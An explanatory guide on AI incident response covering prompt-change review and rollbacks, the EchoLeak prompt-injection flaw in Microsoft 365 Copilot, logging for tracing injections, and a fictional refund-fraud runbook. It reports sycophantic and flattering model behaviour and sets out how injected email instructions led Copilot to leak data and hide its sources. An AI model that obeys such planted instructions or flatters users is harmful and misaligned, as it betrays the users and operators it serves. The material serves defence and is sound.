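Suppose the online shop wants its assistant to be kinder to upset customers, and an engineer writes a new line for the system prompt. She saves the new prompt as a numbered version, with a record of the weights, filters and tools it is used with. A second person reads the change and approves it. The release system should reject any version without that approval, however senior the person trying to release it. xAI's problem in May seems to have been that people could bypass its review.

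The team then runs offline tests on the complete service. These should include awkward cases, such as a customer who dropped her kettle and insists that it arrived broken. If the results are good, the team releases the new version to a small share of traffic as a canary release.

The team also sets a stop condition, so that software can return those customers to the old version without waiting for a meeting. Suppose four in every thousand conversations normally end in a complaint. If 2,000 conversations go to the new version, the team should expect about eight complaints, and it might set the software to stop at sixteen. If complaints arrive independently, a harmless change would reach sixteen less than 1% of the time. A change that doubled the complaint rate would reach it only about 53% of the time, and one that tripled the rate about 97% of the time. Catching smaller harms takes more conversations,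 so it makes sense to raise the share sent to the new version in stages and repeat the check at each stage before the full release.

OpenAI monitored the results closely for two days, but only after the update had reached all users. If it had paused the rollout at a tenth of its users over that weekend, tens of millions of people would still have been trying the new model. Complaints would probably have arrived nearly as fast, and most users would never have received the flattering version.

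A stop condition based on user approval would not have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o, because people liked it in testing. The shop could easily make the same mistake, because an assistant that gives in to every upset customer will get fewer complaints. The team should therefore also set a limit on the average refund per conversation.

### What a rollback has to restore

An assistant's behaviour depends on its weights, system prompt, filters, tool definitions and cached state, which must be compatible with each other. A tool definition describes what a tool does and what inputs it takes. Suppose the shop's release changed the refund tool and the prompt to use pence instead of pounds. If engineers restore only the old tool, the model will enter 3400 for a £34 refund and the tool will try to refund £3,400, which the £50 limit should stop. If they restore only the old prompt, the model will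 enter 34 and the customer will get 34 pence, an error that no upper limit will prevent.

After a rollback, a filter tuned to the new model's wording may also block good answers from the old one. An emergency prompt line telling a flattering model to be less agreeable could make its predecessor needlessly cold, so engineers restoring the old weights should check whether that line still belongs in the prompt. In July, restoring an earlier copy of Grok's prompt file would have achieved nothing if the upstream code kept adding the old instructions.

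Cached state, which includes conversation histories, stored answers, and notes about each user, is the easiest part of a rollback to forget. A bad answer in a conversation's history goes back into the model with the next message, even after engineers have restored everything else. OpenAI found that its memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. After saving copies, the team may have to clear stored answers and end conversations that began under the bad version.

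Some effects of a harmful change remain outside the operator's control after the change is withdrawn. In mid-July 2025, xAI admitted that its new model, Grok 4, mishandled the question "What is your surname?" The model had no surname, so it searched the web, found the meme about the earlier incident and answered "MechaHitler". A rollback could not remove the meme from the internet, so xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity.

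It is safest to store all the parts as a single release, with one version number and a hash for each file, and to practise restoring it before an emergency. Engineers also need a quicker response, because a full rollback can take a day, as OpenAI's did. In the meantime, they can patch the prompt or switch the bot off, and the shop could pass refund requests to its human staff.

### Should prompts be controlled like code?

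If xAI's release system had enforced a second approval, one employee acting alone couldn't have made the unauthorised prompt change in February, and the unauthorised May change would have needed an accomplice or a break-in. An automatic comparison of the running prompt with the approved one would also have exposed the May change within minutes, without relying on users to notice it.

Reviewers can approve a harmful change because the effects of a prompt are often harder to predict than those of a line of code. The instruction "reply to the post just like a human" looks harmless, and xAI had to run experiments to find out that it wasn't. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short also passed weeks of internal testing. Changes to a model's weights are even harder to review, because nobody can tell from reading billions of altered numbers that the model now flatters users.

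More tests will help catch failures that somebody has thought of, which now include sycophancy. For failures nobody has anticipated, OpenAI's expert testers were its best means of detection, even though they couldn't quantify what bothered them. Letting testers like these hold up a release would cause some unnecessary delays. But OpenAI had made only five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year, so it could reasonably have waited a few days while somebody worked out why the model felt off.

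## Prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the logs needed to trace it

A rollback undoes a change to the service, but indirect prompt injection requires no such change because the attacker's text arrives in material the service is supposed to read. The team first has to find out which document caused the harm, and often can't do so from ordinary logs. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why. Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software, including Outlook, Word and Teams. Until May 2025, an outsider could make it disclose a company's internal data by sending an employee one email, without anyone clicking on anything.

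### From the report to the fix

Researchers at the security startup Aim Security spent about three months working out how Copilot operates. They found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft privately. According to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025), Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side". He blamed the delay partly on the flaw's novelty, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) says Microsoft made the final fix on its own servers in May. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June.

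The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US standards institute NIST gave it 7.5. According to the copy of the entry in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, both judged that the attack was easy, required no account and could expose a lot of confidential data. But Microsoft also judged that an attacker could reach beyond the vulnerable component and do slight tampering. The wider reach accounts for most of the gap, and Microsoft was probably right about it, because Copilot can read mail, files and chats stored in other services.

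Microsoft stated in its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), that it had fully mitigated the flaw, that customers needed to do nothing and that nobody had exploited it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also recorded no exploitation. In *EchoLeak*, a short account, the Aim Labs research team repeated Microsoft's assurance that the flaw had affected no customers, but added that Copilot's default settings had very likely put any given organisation at risk.

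Customers can't easily check the assurance, though it may well be correct. Microsoft didn't explain in the advisory how it had searched for earlier attacks, and a successful attack would have looked like an ordinary answer. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had no patch to install or version number to look up.

### What a responder needs to know about the attack

The attack began when an employee received an email containing instructions meant for Copilot. Later, the employee asked Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model followed the instructions and put internal data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's app then automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker's server. A responder therefore has to check several places, including the mail system, the retrieval log,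 the text of the answer and the record of outgoing web requests.

The email could sit in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it to answer a question, so a search of the mail that arrived on the day of the leak might miss it. In Goldman's slightly different version, Copilot scans emails in the background. Reddy and Gujral, whose account is fuller, assume that the employee uses Copilot normally, and "zero-click" means only that she doesn't have to open a link or approve anything.

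Copilot also left the email out of the sources it showed the employee, because the email contained an instruction to do so. An answer's citations are therefore poor evidence of what the model read, and the retrieval system has to keep its own list of what it retrieves.

Aim Labs said anything in the model's context could have leaked, including the chat history, the files Copilot had fetched and the names of users and organisations. If the team saved the full prompt, responders can use it to set an upper limit on what a single answer could have disclosed.

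EchoLeak got past three of Microsoft's defenses: a filter for injected instructions, a check that removed outside links from answers, and a restriction on the addresses from which the app could load content. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes the underlying problem as a combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would prevent this kind of theft, but an office assistant that can't read outside email is much less useful.

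Microsoft fixed this route, but others may remain. In May 2026 it published an advisory for another flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (Microsoft, 2026). The advisory has the same title as the earlier one, but the flaws may have different causes. Google, which has a similar assistant, doesn't expect a permanent fix. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote that prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on."

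### What the dashboard would have shown

Suppose the online shop gives its 500 office staff an assistant that can read their mail and files, and they send it 200,000 requests a month. While handling one of these requests, the assistant leaks the price the shop pays for kettles. As with a leak from the customer assistant, latency and error rate stay normal, and the leak uses almost none of the error budget.

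A confirmed disclosure therefore needs its own alert rule, which pages the on-call responder on the first case. The team has to define "confirmed" in advance. A workable definition is that a log or a credible outside report shows internal data reaching someone who had no right to it. Outside reports matter because Microsoft learned of EchoLeak from researchers. Whoever reads the shop's security mailbox should be able to page the responder directly.

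Suspected disclosures are more common and need a slower queue. If a filter wrongly flags one request in a thousand, it will raise 200 false alarms a month, or about seven a day, and people will soon stop getting up at night to check them. The team can narrow the queue to requests in which retrieval fetched something from outside the company and the assistant then contacted an address the user hadn't mentioned, and review those the same day.

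The team can also confirm some disclosures automatically. It can plant a false record, such as a contract with a supplier that doesn't exist, and page the responder if any part of that record appears in an outgoing request. This produces few false alarms, but it works only if the attacker takes the planted record.

### Tracing a disclosure through the logs

CoSAI lists twelve attributes that an AI service should log. Some, such as latency, are standard for any web service. Seven others are the most useful in an investigation like this one.

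In a fictional example, Dana in the shop's purchasing department asks the staff assistant on Tuesday what the shop agreed with its kettle supplier. This assistant has a tool that fetches web addresses. An email that arrived the previous Friday contains hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and sends the kettle price to an outside server. The table lists each field in the log and what the team would lose by leaving it out.

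| Field | Entry in the fictional log | Question the team can't answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | 7f3a, on every step | Which steps belong to the same request? |
| Identity | Dana, purchasing | Whose permissions did the assistant use? |
| Prompt | Dana's question, with system prompt version 41 | Did Dana ask the assistant to contact the outside server? |
| Retrieved documents | Supplier contract, price list, email 5512 from an outside sender | Where could the instructions have come from? |
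| Model version | Staff assistant 3.2 | Which model should the team use to reproduce the request? |
| Tool calls | Fetch of an unfamiliar outside address containing the kettle price, reply received | Did data leave the company, and what was it? |
| Answer | Accurate summary of the contract, no mention of email 5512 | What did Dana see? |

Losing the list of retrieved documents would do the most damage. Without it, the team would see only that Dana asked an innocent question and the assistant sent the price to a stranger, and they might well suspect Dana. With the list, they can also search for every request that retrieved email 5512. Suppose they find four, and two of those contacted the same outside address. They then search for that address and find a fifth request, which had retrieved a second malicious email, from a different sender, that nobody had reported.

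Without the trace identifier, the team would have to match the steps by time. During working hours the staff send about 19 requests a minute, so several requests could match the same step.

In EchoLeak, the employee's app loaded the image, so a log of the model's tool calls would not have recorded the request. The evidence would have been in the text of the answer and the web traffic records. For this reason, CoSAI recommends keeping logs from connected components, such as web servers and databases. If those logs lack the trace identifier, the team has to match them by address and time.

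The log links email 5512 to the disclosure but doesn't prove that the email caused it, because the model also received two other documents. The team can test this by replaying the request on an isolated copy, with a substitute fetch tool that records addresses without contacting them. If the model tries to send out the price in 14 of 20 replays with the email and in none of 20 without it, the email almost certainly caused the original disclosure. CoSAI also asks operators to preserve the raw output of the original request.

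The number 5512 is no help if someone has since deleted the email. CoSAI's list also has no separate field for where a document came from. The team should record the sender or web address, and a hash of the text as the model received it.

Two of CoSAI's other attributes seem less useful here. One measures drift, or gradual change in inputs and outputs, which a single theft would hardly affect. The other is the model's confidence in its answer. CoSAI suggests that both very low and unusually high confidence may be signs of manipulation, so a responder could learn little from it when looking at one request.

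### Field names that still change

The shop would have an easier time if its gateway, retrieval system and tools all used the same names for these fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many companies use to collect telemetry, is trying to standardize such names for generative AI. It calls them semantic conventions.

The conventions aren't stable yet. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marks the span for a model call (the record of that step in a trace) as "Development". In June 2026 the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository so that they could develop separately. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. He recommends adopting the conventions anyway and keeping track of the version in use.

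The version history compiled by Greptime (2026), a database company, shows why that is necessary. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider and reorganised the chat history. Version 1.40 was the first to include a span for retrieval, so a team with older software may have no standard place to record the documents a model received. Existing software also keeps its old field names by default, so two parts of one service can use different names for the same thing.

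An upgrade may rename a field, and an alert rule that searches for the old name may then stop matching. Nobody will notice, because the rule produces no error. The shop can guard against this by sending a test request through the assistant after each upgrade, with a harmless outside document and a call to a dummy tool. If any of the seven fields is missing from the resulting trace, the shop holds the upgrade.

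### Keeping the evidence without keeping everyone's secrets

These fields create a privacy problem. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, points out that an engineer usually has to read the prompt and the response to understand a bad answer from a language model, whereas she can usually fix a slow database query without reading the data in it. Standard telemetry conventions leave this text out by default because it is sensitive.

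Dana's trace contains a confidential contract and the price list. Other employees may ask the same assistant about a colleague's sick leave or their own pay. If the shop saves every prompt in full, the logs will contain all this, and an attacker who breaks into them can read it without using prompt injection. But an operator that saves too little may be unable to investigate, as Anthropic found in 2025 when its privacy controls kept engineers from the examples they needed.

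One compromise is to have software redact names, account numbers and other sensitive details before saving the text. But if it removes the kettle price from the tool call, the responder can see that something was sent out, but not what. It is better to replace each detail with the same label wherever it appears. If "price 17" appears in both the price list and the outgoing request, she can see which item leaked without seeing the price. Redaction software will still miss some personal details in free text.

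Another is to delete the text after a short time, but this can leave too little evidence to trace an attack. In the case of EchoLeak, a customer that kept prompts for 30 days and began searching on 11 June 2025, when the flaw became public, could have looked back only to 12 May. Aim had a working attack in January, and Microsoft finished its fix sometime in May, so the logs would have covered at most three weeks of the vulnerable period, and possibly none of it.

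Restricting access preserves more of the evidence. The shop could keep full prompts in a separate store and let the on-call responder open a trace only by entering an incident number. To avoid delays at night, she could get access immediately and a colleague could review her access the next day. But the shop still holds the sensitive text, and a thief with administrator rights may bypass the restriction.

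Hashes let the team delete the text and still recognise it later. If another company shares a malicious email, the shop can compute its hash and check whether any assistant retrieved the same one. Changing a single character changes the hash, so this won't find an attacker who personalises each email. Hashes of short values give little protection. For example, there are fewer than 10,000 possible prices below £100, so anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret, prevents this as long as the secret stays safe.

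The shop could reasonably keep full text for 30 days under restricted access, and trace identifiers, user identities, model versions, document origins, keyed hashes and the destinations of tool calls for a year. When somebody declares an incident, the system should suspend deletion for the traces involved. Six months after an attack, the team could still find out who retrieved a malicious email and whether the assistant contacted an outside server, but not what it sent. CoSAI advises operators to set retention periods when they design a system, since they cannot recover deleted prompts.

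### Microsoft's detection guidance

In March 2026 Microsoft published guidance for security teams on detecting "prompt abuse", its term for inputs that push an AI system beyond its intended limits. The guidance has five steps, in which the team finds out which AI tools employees use, monitors prompts, restricts what the tools can reach, investigates suspicious activity, and keeps its inventory and training up to date. For the investigation, Microsoft recommends correlating AI activity with outside web addresses and file access, much as the shop's team did with email 5512. The response then includes blocking access or changing permissions, which are containment steps that a runbook should spell out.

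In Microsoft's worked example, a finance analyst asks an AI tool to summarise a news article. The link contains hidden instructions, and the tool adds the whole address to the prompt and produces a misleadingly negative summary. The analyst has done nothing unsafe and no data has left the company, so an alert for confirmed disclosure wouldn't go off. To detect the attack, someone would have to compare the summary with the article or notice the odd address in the prompt log.

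The company may not have a prompt log for this tool, because its security team never approved the tool. The inventory is therefore the most important of the five steps in this example, since the shop's log fields are of no use if Dana pastes the supplier contract into a summariser she found online.

The guidance is less helpful on how well detection works. Microsoft names its own products at every step but gives no false alarm rates or alert thresholds. It also claims that with monitoring and filters in place, "hidden instructions cannot mislead summaries". This is hard to accept because Microsoft's own injection filter missed EchoLeak. The products can still be worth using because, even when the filter fails, they collect records that an investigator needs.

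### Prompt injection in real use

Researchers reported EchoLeak before anyone is known to have used it. In 2026 several teams looked for injections that people had deployed, and searched mostly on the public web, where they are easiest to find.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public archive from October 2025, for 3,963 telltale phrases. More than half of the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials that discuss prompt injection. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 web pages, or about eight pages in a million. They found about 3,300 more injections through two search services for internet-connected machines.

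Site operators themselves had placed about 80% of the injections in the main archive. Some wanted to keep AI systems away from their content or to identify automated visitors, and others wanted to improve their reputation. Most of the injections weren't attempts to steal anything, and one common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Comments and other visitor contributions, where a malicious kettle review would appear, accounted for only 1.8%.

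The team also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injections. Smaller models complied with the injections in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Preserving that structure is an easy change for an operator whose retrieval system strips web pages to bare text, although it may help less against an attacker who tailors the injection to one particular assistant.

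Google reported similar results in April 2026 from its own scans of the same archive. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a few attempts to steal data, which looked more like experiments than serious attacks. It saw no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so it is hard to judge how much the rise matters.

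Some people do use injection for gain. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the first case it had seen of an injection meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. The attacker could profit without stealing any data.

These scans probably undercount careful attacks, because both archive studies began by searching for known phrases, and a careful attack can read like normal business correspondence, as the EchoLeak email did. Neither study covered private mailboxes. If the shop's assistants read 100,000 web pages a month, chosen at random from the archive, the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found would give fewer than one injection a month. But that rate can't be used to estimate how often attackers will deliberately target the shop by emailing its purchasing department.

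## A published playbook turned into a prompt injection runbook

A good trace shows which document misled an assistant, but the responder still has to decide what to switch off, who may do it and when it is safe to switch it back on. CoSAI, whose list of log fields the shop used, includes a sample playbook for prompt injection in its AI Incident Response Framework. The sample has too little detail to follow during an incident, but the rest of the framework supplies most of what a runbook needs.

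### What the framework contains

CoSAI's governing board approved the framework on 27 October 2025. OASIS Open, the standards body that hosts the coalition, announced it three weeks later in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). Josiah Hagen of Trend Micro and Vinay Bansal of Cisco led the work, and the editors included people from IBM, Microsoft, Lenovo and Thomson Reuters.

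The playbook is based on SP 800-61, NIST's incident response guide. Revision 3, published in 2025, organises the work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. CoSAI gives AI examples for each, such as encrypting saved copies of a model's weights under "protect" and revoking leaked keys under "respond". But CoSAI's workflow follows the four phases of NIST's previous revision: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident review. This does little harm, because responders already know the older sequence and it converts more easily into a runbook.

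The framework also classifies incidents in two different ways. The executive summary groups them into performance failures, security vulnerabilities, bias, and misuse, while the main text groups them into data, models, deployment, infrastructure, and user interaction. Prompt injection appears by name only in the second list, under deployment. A team should use one list consistently, because responders choose a runbook based on the incident's class.

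The six sample playbooks cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, poisoned agent memory, poisoned tags in a retrieval system, stolen cloud credentials, and a combined attack on memory and retrieval. CoSAI wrote them in the style of CACAO, a format that lets security software run a playbook automatically. But the prompt injection sample uses a "decision" step, which isn't among the CACAO step types the framework lists. A team would probably have to rewrite the sample before software could run it.

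### What the sample playbook leaves out

In the sample playbook for prompt injection, software scans users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack wording. If it finds none, the playbook ends. If the wording is in a user's message, the team suspends the session and a person reviews it. If it is in the agent's configuration, the team takes the agent offline. If it is in a retrieved document, the team filters the document or lowers its ranking. In all three cases, the playbook ends with an alert to the security team and an entry in the incident log.

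Suppose a poisoned review of a kettle led the shop's support assistant to hand out refunds. The branch for retrieved documents has no containment step for tools, so the refund tool would stay on. Nobody would copy evidence, look for other affected customers or test the fix. If the scan didn't flag the wording of the review, the playbook would end at once, however many refunds had gone out. CoSAI's own playbook outline includes severity criteria, recovery procedures and a communication plan, but the sample has none of them.

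Much of what is missing appears elsewhere in the framework. For containment, CoSAI advises disabling tools for agents, quarantining data sources for retrieval systems and resetting memory for assistants that have it. In the playbook for poisoned retrieval tags, the team removes the item from the index, has a person review it and then rebuilds the index. The shop can combine these steps, but it has to add the times and owners itself.

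### The incident, step by step

In this fictional incident, someone hides instructions about refunds in a review of a £34 kettle and posts it on a Monday morning. The shop's software adds the review to the retrieval index, the searchable store of text that the assistant draws on. The assistant also keeps short notes about each customer so that they needn't repeat themselves when they return. Until Wednesday afternoon, few customers ask a question that retrieves the review.

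| Time | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14:02 | Answer a page reporting 20 kettle refunds in an hour, against a usual two | On-call responder |
| 14:06 | Read three traces, find the same review in each, declare an incident | On-call responder, as acting incident commander |
| 14:08 | Disable the refund tool and send refund requests to staff | On-call AI engineer |
| 14:12 | Copy the review, take it out of the index, disconnect the customer notes | On-call AI engineer |
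| 14:15–15:00 | Copy the notes, index, traces, system prompt and tool definitions; suspend log deletion | Security analyst |
| 15:00–17:00 | Find the other affected sessions | Security analyst and payments staff |
| 17:00–18:00 | Delete the false notes and rebuild the index | AI engineer, after the analyst confirms the copies |
| Thursday 9:00–13:00 | Test the fix | An engineer who didn't write it |
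| Thursday 14:00 | Restore the tool for 1% of conversations, with staff approving each refund | Incident commander and product owner |
| Friday 10:00 | Raise the share to 10%, without approvals | Incident commander and product owner |
| Monday 10:00 | Restore the tool for everyone | Incident commander and product owner |

At 14:02 the responder can't tell whether this is an attack, because a bad batch of kettles would cause the same jump in refunds. The responder can tell from the traces, which show that the assistant refunded one customer who had asked how to descale his kettle and another who had asked whether the kettle came in red.

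The engineer disables the tool by revoking the assistant's refund key in the payments system. Adding a line to the system prompt that forbids refunds would be weaker, since the review has already overridden the instructions there. *When the Playbook Breaks*, an article by security consultants (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), recommends being able to cut an agent's access to one connected system within minutes and without redeploying the application. The shop's assistant handles ten million requests a month, or about 230 a minute, so keeping the rest of the service running is well worthwhile.

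CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment, whereas the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence insufficient security incident response* advises stopping ongoing harm first and keeping containment reversible. This incident calls for each at a different step. The key can be revoked before copying because revoking it destroys no evidence, and waiting 45 minutes for the copies would allow another 15 refunds, worth £510, at 20 an hour. Deleting the notes has to wait until they are copied, because it destroys evidence and can't be undone. Disconnecting them at 14:12 stops them doing harm in the meantime and keeps them from changing while the analyst copies them.

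OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) includes time limits, which CoSAI lacks. For the most severe incidents, its example allows 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. The shop meets the first two limits but misses the third for the refund tool, although the assistant never stops answering. An eight-hour limit on every tool would push the team to rush tests late in the evening, even though staff can handle refunds by hand until the next day. It makes more sense to apply the limit to the service as a whole and restore each tool when it passes its tests.

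### Finding the other affected sessions

The analyst searches the retrieval log for the review and finds that 96 sessions have retrieved it since Monday. The assistant gave refunds in 47 of them, and payments staff decide that 41 of these were unjustified.

This search misses some cases. In several sessions, the assistant wrote in the customer's notes that kettles qualify for a refund without a return. The analyst finds 12 customers with such a note. Five of them had come back for one more session each, and in three of those sessions the assistant refunded the customer again without retrieving the review. The total is now 44 wrong refunds, worth £1,496.

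Meghnagi and colleagues advise responders to ask what the attacker could have reached from a compromised session, as well as what the attacker did. The assistant's key gives access to one customer's order and, in this example, to refunds of no more than £50 per session, so refunds across 101 affected sessions can't exceed £5,050. This limit is useful within the first hour, when the analyst has a list of sessions but nobody has checked each refund.

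Amazon Web Services' *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* takes another approach. It lists seven things to investigate: access, infrastructure changes, changes to the AI components, changes to data stores, the model's inputs and outputs, private data, and what the application can do. In its worked example, an intruder finds credentials in a public code repository, removes the application's guardrails and uploads false data to its knowledge base.

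The shop should use that list to rule out a break-in, since an intruder might have planted the review. But the person who posted it used the website as anyone would. Access, infrastructure and the AI components would all look normal, and the data store would show a routine update. The evidence would be in the model's inputs and outputs and in its use of the refund tool.

Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't record prompts and answers by default, so customers can't investigate them unless they have already turned on logging. AWS also points out that when an AI application calls another service, the log lists the AI service as the caller. At the shop, a payments log of this kind would list the assistant as the caller for all 44 refunds, and the analyst would need the trace identifier to connect each one to a customer. AWS assigns no owners or deadlines, so its list is most useful as a checklist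 for the analyst between 15:00 and 17:00.

### Why rolling back the model doesn't help

CoSAI's containment steps include returning to an earlier model, but nobody changed the model in this incident, and an earlier version would receive the same review and the same notes. The team would have to test whether that version obeys them more or less often.

Restoring Sunday's copy of the index would remove the review, but it would also discard three days of price changes and policy updates, and the next routine update would add the review again. The engineer therefore removes the review from the website, blocks it from future updates and rebuilds the index from the remaining documents. The rebuild is necessary because an index may hold one document in several pieces, so deleting a single entry can leave others behind.

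The engineer has to decide how many notes to delete. Deleting only the 12 false notes the analyst found keeps the most useful information, but the analyst may have missed others that were worded differently. Deleting every note written since Monday is safer, but some customers will have to explain themselves again. The second option is probably better for a tool that pays out money.

Either way, the copies have to exist first. The analyst found three of the wrong refunds only through the notes. If the engineer had wiped the notes at 14:12, those three sessions would have looked like unexplained errors. Replaying the conversations afterwards would probably produce different notes. The analyst also records each copy's hash, who made the copy and when, in case the shop later has to show a bank or a court that nobody altered it.

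### Testing a fix when answers vary

Removing one review doesn't stop the next one, so the team also changes the service. The payments system will reject any refund from the assistant unless the order has a return number or a member of staff has approved it. This rule is in ordinary software, so ordinary tests can check it. The team also puts customer reviews in a separate, labelled part of the prompt and tells the model not to take instructions from them, which takes repeated trials to test.

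If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the team needs enough clean trials to push that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

An upper bound of 1% on the failure rate takes 299 clean trials, and a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995. In general, n clean trials give a bound of about 3 ÷ n.

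The shop can choose its bound by working out how much harm a failure would do. The review reached about 32 sessions a day. At a 1% failure rate, a similar review would cause about one attempted refund every three days, and the payments rule should stop most of those. If the tool could send customer records to outsiders, a 1% failure rate would be far too high, and the team should rely on a rule outside the model rather than a better test score.

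Before testing the fix, the engineer replays the 96 saved conversations on an isolated copy of the old service, with the review restored and a dummy refund tool. The assistant attempts an unjustified refund in 39 of them. This shows that the test can reproduce the problem; otherwise, a clean result would mean little. She then runs 300 different conversations through the new version, some saved and some written by testers, with the malicious text reworded. If none produces an unjustified refund attempt, the team can state an upper bound of 1% on the rate of such attempts.

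Running 20 saved conversations 15 times each would be easier, but it gives much weaker evidence. If one kind of conversation in ten still triggers the fault, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 is of that kind, and repeating them won't help. The team also has to set the number of trials in advance. If it plans 473 trials, it can see one failure and still claim a 1% bound, but it can't claim any bound if it adds trials after each failure until the result looks acceptable.

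Passing the test shows only that the assistant resists attacks like those tested, and an attacker can write something nobody at the shop thought of. Staff therefore approve each refund on the first day, and the tool returns in stages. The engineer must also check that customers with broken kettles still get their money, since an assistant that refuses every refund would pass the injection test. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend rerunning a standing set of both kinds of test after every fix, because changing a prompt or filter can alter seemingly unrelated behaviour.

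### Who may take a model offline

CoSAI's responsibility table gives the incident commander the final say on taking a model offline. The legal and compliance team advises on the decision, and the communications team is informed. The commander is also accountable for the postmortem.

CoSAI presents the table as an example to adapt, and the shop would need to adapt it. Consulting a lawyer is reasonable during business hours but could delay the response by an hour at three in the morning. The table has no row for disabling a single tool, a much smaller decision than taking down the assistant, or for restoring either one. It also doesn't name a deputy in case the commander doesn't answer the phone.

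The shop could let the on-call responder disable any tool without asking, and take the whole assistant offline if the commander hasn't replied within five minutes. The legal team would agree to this in advance. Restoring a tool would require both the commander and the product owner, who is responsible for the assistant as a business service. Stopping a tool should be easier than restoring it, because an unnecessary stop sends some customers to a human for an afternoon, while restoring it too early can start the incident again.

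OWASP has a "Model Governance Lead" decide on rollbacks and shutdowns, and also check documentation, versions and compliance with policy. That person will know a lot about the model but may not be on the on-call rota. A company that copies both documents could end up with two people who each think the other makes the decision, so it has to choose one. The commander seems the better choice for stopping a service, and the governance lead could reasonably have a say in restoring it.

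OWASP is more helpful on staffing. It suggests a team of five to seven for companies with fewer than 200 employees, with people filling more than one role. For companies of up to 2,000, which would include the shop, it suggests eight to fifteen people, with an engineer and a data scientist taking weekly turns as "model-on-call".

### What the model's provider has to do

The shop rents its model from another company, as most operators do. CoSAI makes the provider responsible for the model's general robustness, its safety training, its standard guardrails and the security of the servers it runs on. The operator is responsible for the prompt and everything that goes into it, for its own filters, and for detecting incidents. Under this division, the shop is responsible for almost every step in the runbook, since it chose to put customer reviews in the prompt and to connect the model to the payments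 system.

The shop still depends on the provider in two ways. The test results apply to one version of the model, so the shop needs a version that won't change without notice, or it will have to repeat the tests after every update. It also needs a contact at the provider who will accept reports of attacks that other customers might face. CoSAI advises settling such duties in the contract and has published a separate Shared Responsibility Framework (CoSAI, 2026).

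Responsibility is less clearly divided when the provider supplies the whole assistant, including retrieval. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical electricity grid operator whose vendor-supplied assistant recommends an unsafe switching action after someone tampers with one of its sources. They expect unclear responsibility between vendor and operator to slow the response. Such an operator may be unable to quarantine a document or read the retrieval log itself, and should find out before signing the contract whether the vendor will do both at night.

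### How well tested the playbooks are

The main weakness of CoSAI's framework is how little of it comes from real AI incidents. Four of its five case studies summarise attacks that academics carried out for research papers. The fifth covers the 2019 theft of data on more than 106 million people from the bank Capital One, which did not involve an AI system. The study behind the prompt injection case showed that hidden text could bias ChatGPT's recommendations, peer reviews and financial summaries. None of those attacks spent money through a tool, which may be why the sample playbook has no step for disabling a tool.

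CoSAI had few public incidents to draw on in 2025, and research attacks can turn out to be realistic, as EchoLeak was. A paper can show that an attack works, but only a real incident or a good exercise can show whether a tired responder will find the right switch, or how many affected sessions the first search will miss.

The gap remained in July 2026, when Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) published *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. These experts ranked incident response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities. Gekker and colleagues call for "operationally validated" playbooks suited to different roles in the supply chain, and advise anyone planning a new one to review existing efforts first. The paper discloses that some of its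 authors work for companies that sell AI security services and could gain from the agenda, but it doesn't list playbooks among the recommendations that would help those companies.

CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a scenario, and practical drills that measure response times. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest a tabletop exercise in which an indirect injection steals data through retrieval. Neither publishes results from an exercise, so a team can't yet see how long other companies take or which steps they tend to get wrong.

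The shop can produce its own results at little expense. On a test copy of the service, an engineer plants a harmless review and creates 20 affected sessions, three of which a responder can find only through the customer notes. She then pages the on-call responder and measures how long it takes to disable the tool, how many sessions the team finds, and whether anyone deletes the notes before copying them. A team that finds 17 has probably forgotten to search the notes. If several companies ran the same exercise and published their figures, they would provide some of the validation that Gekker and colleagues want.

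### How prepared companies say they are

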